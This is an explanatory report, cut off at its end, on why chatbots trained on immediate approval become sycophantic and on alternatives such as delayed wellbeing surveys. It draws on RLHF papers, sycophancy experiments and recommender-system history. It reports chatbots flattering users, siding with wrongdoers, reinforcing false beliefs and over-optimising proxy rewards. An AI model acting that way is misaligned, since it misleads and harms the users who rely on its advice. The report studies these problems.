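# Training chatbots on long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval

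## What are chatbots rewarded for now, and what would replace it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI is a large language model (a program that writes text one fragment at a time) that a company has tuned to hold conversations. As part of that tuning, the company shows people the model's answers, records which ones they like, and adjusts the model to write more answers like those. This works well when people can tell at once whether an answer is good, as with a clear summary or code that runs. It can work less well for advice about a marriage or a career, because the answer that feels best on the day may be the one that agrees with the user, who may regret following it a month later. Researchers use the word sycophancy for agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not justify.

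Several proposals would reward chatbots for something slower or more considered than instant approval. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being, while keeping immediate preference as the objective for coding, summarising and similar work. The changes required depend on where approval is used in making chatbots now, and it is used in more than one place.

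### How a company tunes a model

A chatbot starts as a pre-trained model, which has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it continues the text it is given but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the untuned model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online-gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

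The standard recipe for turning a language model into an assistant comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like that answer.

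The usual way to get numbers out of comparisons is to let the gap between two scores stand for the strength of a preference. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth or consequences, so anything that led raters to choose answer A, including a pleasant tone, raises A's score.

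People take no part in the third step, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The three steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective" and a model can over-optimise it.

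Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the tuning had captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The labellers judged answers as soon as they read them, and the procedure had no step for finding out what an answer led to.

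Developers have since added other rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result without relying on a rater's taste. For open-ended questions, a judge model can mark an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats both as established alternatives to RLHF, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports that point to their use in large-scale training. Modern chatbots are therefore trained on a mixture of rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rewards for ChatGPT include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI adds that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o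 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, does. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on trained annotators' choices. The team compared three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weights on hearts were 0, 0.1 and 0.3. As this weight rose, the replies became more cheerful, and the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and then by 16%. The heart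 predictor also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since users seldom give a heart to a refusal. The team relied on the safety reward to counteract that.

A reward can also change a chatbot's behaviour outside the setting it was designed for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in goblin metaphors in ChatGPT to one reward signal. The company had designed the signal to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but it also favoured answers that mentioned creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, though, goblin mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. A well-being reward meant only for personal conversations, or an approval reward meant only for casual ones, would probably affect other conversations too.

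### The test on live users

After training, models go through a second round of selection. OpenAI puts a candidate model through sets of test questions, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. It then runs an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

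Meta tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts. The version with no weight on hearts received about 1,000 hearts per million replies. A weight of 0.1 raised that to about 1,097 (9.7% more), and a weight of 0.3 raised it to about 1,280 (28% more). The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain than its reported p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have written many of them.

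A/B tests select for what users like, even though they don't change the models being tested. During training, Han and colleagues generated four answers at a time and updated the model on the one that scored best. A company that builds several candidate models and releases the one with the most thumbs-up does the same with whole models. So if it removed thumbs ratings from the training reward but still used them to choose which model to release, it would still be selecting for approval. A/B tests also don't measure what happens after they end. If a user is delighted with flattering advice during the test but regrets it three months later, the results still count that user as satisfied.

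### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Hearts, thumbs and contractors' rankings are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the true goal. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives the example of central banks that targeted a quantity related to inflation, after which the relationship usually broke down. The paper points out that training a neural network makes a measure into a target by definition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme. If a proxy occasionally overrates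 answers enormously, a search for the highest scores will find those answers. This line of work mostly assumed that the gap was independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and still found a case in which frequent extreme errors lead to over-optimisation.

Meta's hearts are a small-scale example of the law. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, against 0.72% for the version with none. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Per million replies, that is roughly 280 extra hearts and 20,800 extra farewells.

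### What could take the place of instant approval

All the human signals so far are ratings that someone gives during or just after a response. The proposed replacements change when the response is judged, what question the judge answers, or who or what judges it.

A delayed survey asks the user, days or weeks later, whether the chatbot's help was worthwhile. By then the user may know how the advice turned out. Measures of reported wellbeing ask people how their lives are going, usually through a standard questionnaire that doesn't mention the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues suggest two that psychologists already use, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers components of flourishing such as relationships and meaning. Fondness for the chatbot has less influence on these answers, but everything else in the person's life affects them.

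Expert judgment changes who rates a conversation but not necessarily when, since a clinician or other specialist can rate it the same day. Often the expert writes the rubric and a model applies it. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) calculates the reward as the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a rubric gives weight 3 to "does not endorse an accusation without evidence" and weight 1 to "acknowledges the user's distress", a warm answer that endorses the user's unsupported accusation against an absent spouse scores 1/4. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of whoever or whatever checks the criteria.

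A developer could use any of these signals as a training reward, as a test that a model must pass before release, or as a measure to watch after release. Han and colleagues used hearts in all three ways. They used the heart predictor to supply a reward in training. They also used it to check candidate models because, across ten earlier versions, its average score had correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version went on to receive. Finally, they counted actual hearts in the live A/B test.

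A training reward has to score every answer the model tries out, whereas a release test or a live measure needs only an average over a group of users. A survey that few people answer and that arrives weeks late is therefore harder to use as a training reward. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from a response than heart reactions are.

Training also puts more pressure on the proxy than a release check does. Meta's training ran for about 10,000 steps on batches of 128, so there were more than a million opportunities to reinforce something the heart predictor overrated. The release check's 0.95 comes from a record of ten models, none trained directly on hearts, so it was measured without strong optimization pressure. Anderson and colleagues propose using opt-in follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated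 them.

### A worked example

In this example, a user describes a business plan with a serious hole in it and asks whether to quit a job to pursue it. One answer points out the hole, and the other calls the plan brilliant. Each answer has two invented scores between 0 and 1, one for the user's immediate rating and one for later benefit, meaning how much good the answer does in the end.

| Answer | Immediate rating | Later benefit |
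|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Let the reward put weight $w$ on the immediate rating and $1-w$ on later benefit. Then

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.55w + 0.70(1-w) = 0.70 - 0.15w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.75w + 0.40(1-w) = 0.40 + 0.35w$$

The flattering and honest answers earn the same reward at $w = 0.6$, and the honest one earns more only below that. A company that lowered $w$ from 0.9 to 0.7 could truthfully announce that it had tripled the weight on later benefit, but the flattering answer would still earn more.

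Small differences in reward can produce large differences in behaviour. Lambert shows that, with the drift penalty in place, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and the starting model gives each of two answers half the time. At $w = 0.8$, the flattering answer's reward is 0.10 higher than the other's, and the trained model gives it about 88% of the time. At $w = 0.5$, its reward is 0.05 lower, and its share drops to about 27%.

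This assumes that later benefit is measured correctly. Suppose the follow-up survey reaches the user while the new business still looks promising, and records 0.60 for the flattering answer instead of the true value of 0.40. The threshold falls from 0.6 to one third, so a company that chose $w = 0.5$ to discourage flattery would reward it instead. If the survey records 0.70, the same as for the honest answer, the flattering answer earns the higher reward whenever the immediate rating has any weight.

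## How far does what users like differ from what helps them?

The business-plan example used invented scores, which rated the flattering answer higher at first but lower in the end. To measure real scores, researchers would have to randomly assign people flattering or honest advice, record what they thought of it, and follow them long enough to see how things turned out. Four studies have each done part of this. The oldest covers only what raters choose, not what happens to anyone afterwards.

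### Agreement in the training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at the comparisons that train reward models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which fitted better with what the user already believed. The team used the features to predict the crowd-workers' choices:

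$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The team estimated the weight $\alpha_i$. The formula is the same as the reward model's, except that a weighted sum of features replaces the difference between two scores. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the team had held back, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

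Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature moved an answer's chance of winning more than about 6 percentage points from 50%.

Training can magnify even a small preference for agreement, as it did in the business-plan example. If a reward model learned the full 6-point effect exactly, the agreeing answer would score 0.24 higher than an otherwise identical one. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with $\beta = 0.1$ (an invented value), the ideal trained model would give the agreeing answer about 92% of the time, though real training stops short of that.

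The team also followed Claude 2, an Anthropic model, through its reinforcement learning and found that two kinds of sycophancy increased. The model's feedback on a text depended more on whether the user claimed to like it, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But some sycophancy was there before this stage, so the reward model cannot have been its only source.

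In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined where sycophancy originates by testing 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of open models. They found that pre-trained models seldom dropped a stated answer because the user objected, while every version with further training did so. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating written examples as well as learning from preferences, so this result doesn't show that training on approval alone causes the behaviour.

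### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked the same people how much they liked a chatbot's answer and what they now planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 chatbots side with the user. Given general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or proposed in 39% of cases. The chatbots' rate averaged 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, because the charts plot each model's difference from the human figure.

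The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster is automatically zero. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of them. The figure for general advice counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the median model was 885 of 3,027. The chatbots' rate is still well above the humans' when the replies are counted in other ways.

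The three experiments that followed had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, as the person the community had judged to be at fault. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person was randomly assigned a version that took their side or one that did not.

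The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Written dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Written dispute, stated source varied (801) | Live chat about own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
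| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, sycophantic replies made people less willing to make amends but got better ratings. In the live chat, willingness to make amends was about 10% lower with the sycophantic chatbot, while rated quality was about 9% higher. In the messages from the written disputes, about 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

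Two further results suggest that a rating at the end of the chat would not reveal the problem. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People who mistake flattery for a neutral opinion have no reason to rate it lower. The team also told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The AI label lowered trust in the reply but did not weaken its effect on participants' judgment.

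The main weakness is that the live chat compared a flattering chatbot with a condemning one. According to the preprint, the team instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measures the difference between approval and condemnation, and can't show how much of the effect comes from either. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took "neutral" replies for approval. The experiment also doesn't show that users would prefer a flatterer to a chatbot that disagreed tactfully and honestly.

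The live chat results are also hard to interpret because nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the team had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants presumably owed no apology, and for them being less willing to apologise is no loss. The written disputes avoid this problem because the community had given a verdict, but participants had to judge someone else's behaviour as if it were their own.

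The "later" outcomes in these experiments were also measured within minutes. The live session took about 20 minutes, and people reported their intentions before they had a chance to act on them. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance, which would have spoiled any follow-up. It is unknown whether the participants would have apologised the next morning anyway, or whether any friendship suffered.

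### Two to three weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked what people did after talking to a chatbot. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% came back for a second session two to three weeks later.

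By then, 75.6% of those who had talked about a personal matter reported following the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions, 59.5% did. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that another model rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and life satisfaction, into a single wellbeing score. Straight after the chat, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.15 lower), perhaps because a personal problem is a less cheerful subject than a hobby. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so the researchers could not detect a gain or loss. Giving the chatbot access to the person's details raised the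 follow-up score slightly compared with advice without them, but not above the hobby group's.

The second session also included a question much like those in the delayed surveys that reformers propose: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher than people who hadn't, but the gap was about the same in the hobby group. The advice may have helped equally in both groups. Or people who are ready to change something in their lives may tend both to follow suggestions and to feel better. People who say they followed advice may also say it worked because they think the researchers expect it. A developer who sent the same survey without a comparison group would see only the one-point gap and might take it as evidence that the advice was good.

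The study gives some support to Cheng and colleagues' use of intentions in their experiments. People who said straight after the chat that they meant to follow the advice were more likely to report, weeks later, that they had. Participants' ratings of how valuable the advice was to them did not measurably improve the prediction beyond what intention already predicted. All of this is self-reported, though, and findings about intentions such as taking up running may not apply to intentions such as apologising to a sister.

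This trial can't show that flattery does harm, because it did not vary how much the chatbot flattered users. Another model gave each conversation a general sycophancy score, which was not clearly linked to whether users followed the advice. When Luettgau and colleagues split that score into parts, they found that users followed advice more where the chatbot had flattered them more, but they looked for this only after seeing the data. The users who drew flattery from the chatbot may also have been more inclined to take advice.

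Luettgau and colleagues found that personal advice from a chatbot improved wellbeing no more than a chat with one about hobbies. Since every participant talked to a chatbot, this doesn't show that the advice did nothing. A person might get a good answer about a sore knee and be just as satisfied with life three weeks later as before. One conversation may be too little to change how someone rates their whole life, whereas a trial by OpenAI and MIT looked at weeks of repeated use. Luettgau and colleagues also screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so their result applies to a somewhat safer chatbot than the public one. Without the screening, those replies would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants.

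### Approval and regret in real conversations

Experiments like these leave out the long, intense conversations that cause the most worry, partly for ethical reasons. Anthropic has records of such conversations with its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models graded the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

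The team looked for three dangers, which it calls "disempowerment potential". A conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when the chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on them. It could also lead the user to adopt the chatbot's moral judgment in place of their own, or to let the chatbot make a decision that depends on the user's values, such as what to write to an estranged parent. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%.

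To gauge users' opinions, the team used a separate set of conversations on which people had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three dangers, conversations flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential.

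Some conversations recorded what happened after people acted. In about 50 of these, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once. They wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition, and some reported being blocked or rejected. In about 50 others, people had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies. They had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

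A later survey would not correct the immediate ratings from that second group. Someone who regrets sending a message can say so a month later, but someone who still thinks the chatbot uncovered a plot would probably report that it had been a great help. For these users, the training signal would have to come from someone else.

None of this establishes that thumbs-up clicks reward harm. People choose whether to leave feedback, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The flags mark a potential for harm, and some flagged behaviour is welcome for good reasons. For example, a user who asks for a finished letter is well served if the letter says what they meant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. Their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because they could see regret only if the user expressed it later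 in the same conversation. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%.

These cases are so rare that the average thumbs-up rate across all traffic in a live test would barely change if a model handled them differently. Training would still reinforce the more disempowering answer wherever the reward model scored it higher.

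### Where an immediate rating is a fair guide

Anderson and colleagues would keep immediate ratings for work such as coding because people can judge success there at once, but they have no data of their own on this. *Who's in Charge?* flagged conversations about software at a low rate, which is consistent with their view. But it looked for threats to people's beliefs and values, and a chatbot can write bad code without threatening either.

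A second experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, using 266 common misconceptions, provides better evidence. For each misconception, five crowd-workers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the mistake and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Claude 2's reward model also usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

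The wording of the correction made a large difference. When it only said that the user was wrong, without details, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Even so, part of what looks like a preference for flattery may be a preference for a full explanation, which an honest answer can also provide. The crowd-workers in this experiment also had no personal connection to the question, and someone who already holds the mistaken belief might be harder to persuade.

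These results suggest a slightly different dividing line from the one Anderson and colleagues draw. Approval seems to be a fair guide to whether an answer helps when the user can check it, which depends on the user as well as the task. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but may not notice a security hole until someone exploits it. Someone who has read the original can easily judge a summary, but most people ask for one because they haven't read it, and they may approve of a fluent summary that leaves out the most important point. Some personal questions, however, are easy to check, such as whether a lease allows pets.

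In personal advice, too, what people like doesn't always differ from what helps them. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants in which experts compared chatbot advice on wellbeing with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbots higher on both effectiveness and warmth, so an answer can be pleasant to read and still satisfy a specialist. However, they judged only the text, and nobody checked what happened to people who took the advice. Some evidence also suggests that users notice bad reasoning. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people followed an AI's moral advice less often when it was poorly justified.

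A developer can't simply sort conversations by whether users can judge the help immediately, because one request often contains both parts they can judge and parts they can't. Suppose a user asks for help wording a resignation letter. They can see at once whether the letter is clear and polite, so a thumbs-up is good evidence that it is. But they may not know for a year whether they should have resigned. If the chatbot writes the letter without raising that question, the thumbs-up rewards the omission along with the wording.

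## What happened when YouTube and Facebook ranked content by survey answers?

Someone might click on a promising video title, watch for half an hour and then wish they had gone to bed. A system that measures clicks and watch time would count that as a success. YouTube and Facebook faced this problem years before chatbots were widely used, and both responded by asking users what they thought of what they had just seen.

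YouTube and Facebook run recommender systems, programs that choose which existing videos or posts to show each person and in what order. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user is likely to take on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. The system predicts how likely each action is, multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and puts the items with the highest totals first. A platform can also predict survey answers and add those predictions to the sum.

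*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at a 2023–24 industry workshop were already using surveys about individual items. The one-day workshop had 18 participants from industry and research. Much of the paper's evidence is private experience or leaked Facebook documents, so outsiders can't check all of it. The platforms that attended may also have been unusually interested in the subject. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which also looked at smaller services such as Dailymotion, calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

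### From clicks to valued watchtime

YouTube at first treated a click as a strong sign that a viewer wanted the video. According to the company's own account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, it realised in 2011 that clicks could be misleading. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos that promised the match and find a fan talking about it in a bedroom each time, but every click would still count as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watchtime, a record of which videos people watch and for how long. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change, and Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube reported higher retention in the long run.

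Watchtime is also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching things they don't much value. YouTube therefore introduced "valued watchtime". It asks a sample of viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. It tests the model's predictions against answers left out of the training data.

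The simplest way to turn this into a ranking would be to multiply two predictions:

$$\text{valued minutes} = \text{minutes watched} \times P(\text{four or five stars})$$

In an invented example, the system predicts that a viewer will watch a compilation of clips for 30 minutes, with a 0.3 chance of rating it highly, and a language lesson for 12 minutes, with a 0.9 chance. The compilation has more watchtime, but the lesson ranks first on valued watchtime because it scores 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 minutes and the compilation scores 30 × 0.3 = 9.

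The lesson could easily lose its lead, though. A compilation that held viewers for more than 36 minutes would overtake it, even if they rated the compilation no higher. The ranking also depends on how well the model predicts ratings. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual survey answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. A model with so little information tends to predict ratings close to the average. If the average chance of a high rating is 0.6 and the model moves both videos halfway towards it, the compilation gets 0.45 and the lesson 0.75. The compilation then scores 13.5 valued minutes to the lesson's 9 and ranks first, as it would have without the survey. Weak predictions can still be useful, because small improvements add up over billions of choices, but they leave much of the old ranking in place.

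YouTube has not published its formula, and its 2021 account denies that the system follows a set one. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had an internal measure by that name but had not settled how it worked. YouTube's more recent descriptions are about the system's aims. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's head of growth and discovery, said in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* that the company wanted to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" and used likes, dislikes and survey responses to find out. In 2026, YouTube's help page for video makers said the algorithm's two goals were to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction".

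In another interview, in September 2026, Beaupré said that YouTube judges long-term value by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He said that no single measure is enough and that the weights vary by person, by device, and over time for the same person. The interview included no supporting data, so outsiders can't tell how much a five-star survey answer counts against another ten minutes of viewing. The surveys could carry real weight and still seldom change which video ranks first, as in the business-plan example.

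### What Facebook asked

One of Facebook's survey questions was "Is this post worth your time?" Like YouTube, the company trained models to predict the answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, it used these predictions in ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Although the question isn't about accuracy, people's answers were evidently somewhat related to it. Facebook also used the answers to judge other changes. In 2022 it tried demoting posts that a model predicted people would dismiss by clicking the X in the corner. The "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common.

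The wording of a survey question affects what it can detect. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that it is hard to get people to choose anything but a four or a five on five-point scales. YouTube at one stage responded by making most of the options superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

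In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, a question that invites them to think about everyone else. Former employees have claimed that the company chose this wording because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question as a way to support models for demoting posts. If the former employees are right, the survey served more to justify a judgment Facebook had already made than to discover what users valued, although the method only worked if users agreed with that judgment.

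Facebook's current system uses surveys about personal taste. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, rate how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Because answers are scarce, Meta trains a small model to predict them from the main ranking system's existing predictions. When Meta's older rules identified a video as a true interest, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its identifications are still wrong. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings show that the model learned to predict the survey, but they are not independent evidence that users were better off, because Meta trained the model on the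 same kind of answer.

Researchers at Meta also compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), collecting between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each across 18 countries. The questions covered the user's interests, whether the video was worth the user's time, and how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers favoured the last question because it best predicted whether users came back the next day. Answers to it partly overlapped with answers to the "worth your time" question (the correlation was 0.63 between users' average answers for the same type of content). Choosing survey questions this way gives a company a better forecast of retention, but not necessarily a better measure of what users gained.

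Bakhshi and colleagues showed their questions immediately after the video so that people wouldn't have to rely on memory. Reformers who want chatbot companies to send delayed surveys are asking for the opposite. The closest thing to a delayed survey that Cunningham and colleagues describe is a question at the start of one visit about how the previous one went. The platforms have tried asking people for their opinions on a large scale instead of inferring them from behaviour, but their experience provides much less evidence about the effect of waiting before asking.

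### When a survey-based change reduced visits

When Facebook surveyed users about posts, they were more likely to rate widely seen ones "bad for the world", according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). A team at Facebook trained a model to predict that answer and used it to move such posts down the feed. The change reduced the objectionable content users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary seen by the reporters called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning visits.

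The team then tried a version that covered more posts but demoted each one less. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no authority to make decisions.

*Ranking by engagement* (2023) helps explain why a drop in visits mattered so much. It describes long-run retention, measured by figures such as the number of daily users, as the outcome platforms' leaders care about most. They would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and would even accept fewer daily users for a while if someone could show with confidence that this would bring more later.

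Most tests are too short to show whether an early drop in use will reverse. Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watchtime was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment by removing some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook's test of the "bad for the world" model was as short as most, it could not have shown whether the lost visits would return. The two longer experiments don't prove that those visits would have returned, because both involved quality scores that the companies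 had devised rather than users' survey answers.

Several workshop participants said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, while other surveys were not. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way. Meta has since reported better retention from its interest survey, and Bakhshi and colleagues found the same in a 14-day experiment with their question about returning. But both questions suit the business, because people who say that a video matches their interests, or that they will come back for more, are describing a product they want to use. Facebook had to weaken a different question, the one about the world, which gave users a way to object to posts that kept them visiting.

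### Stated preferences on Twitter

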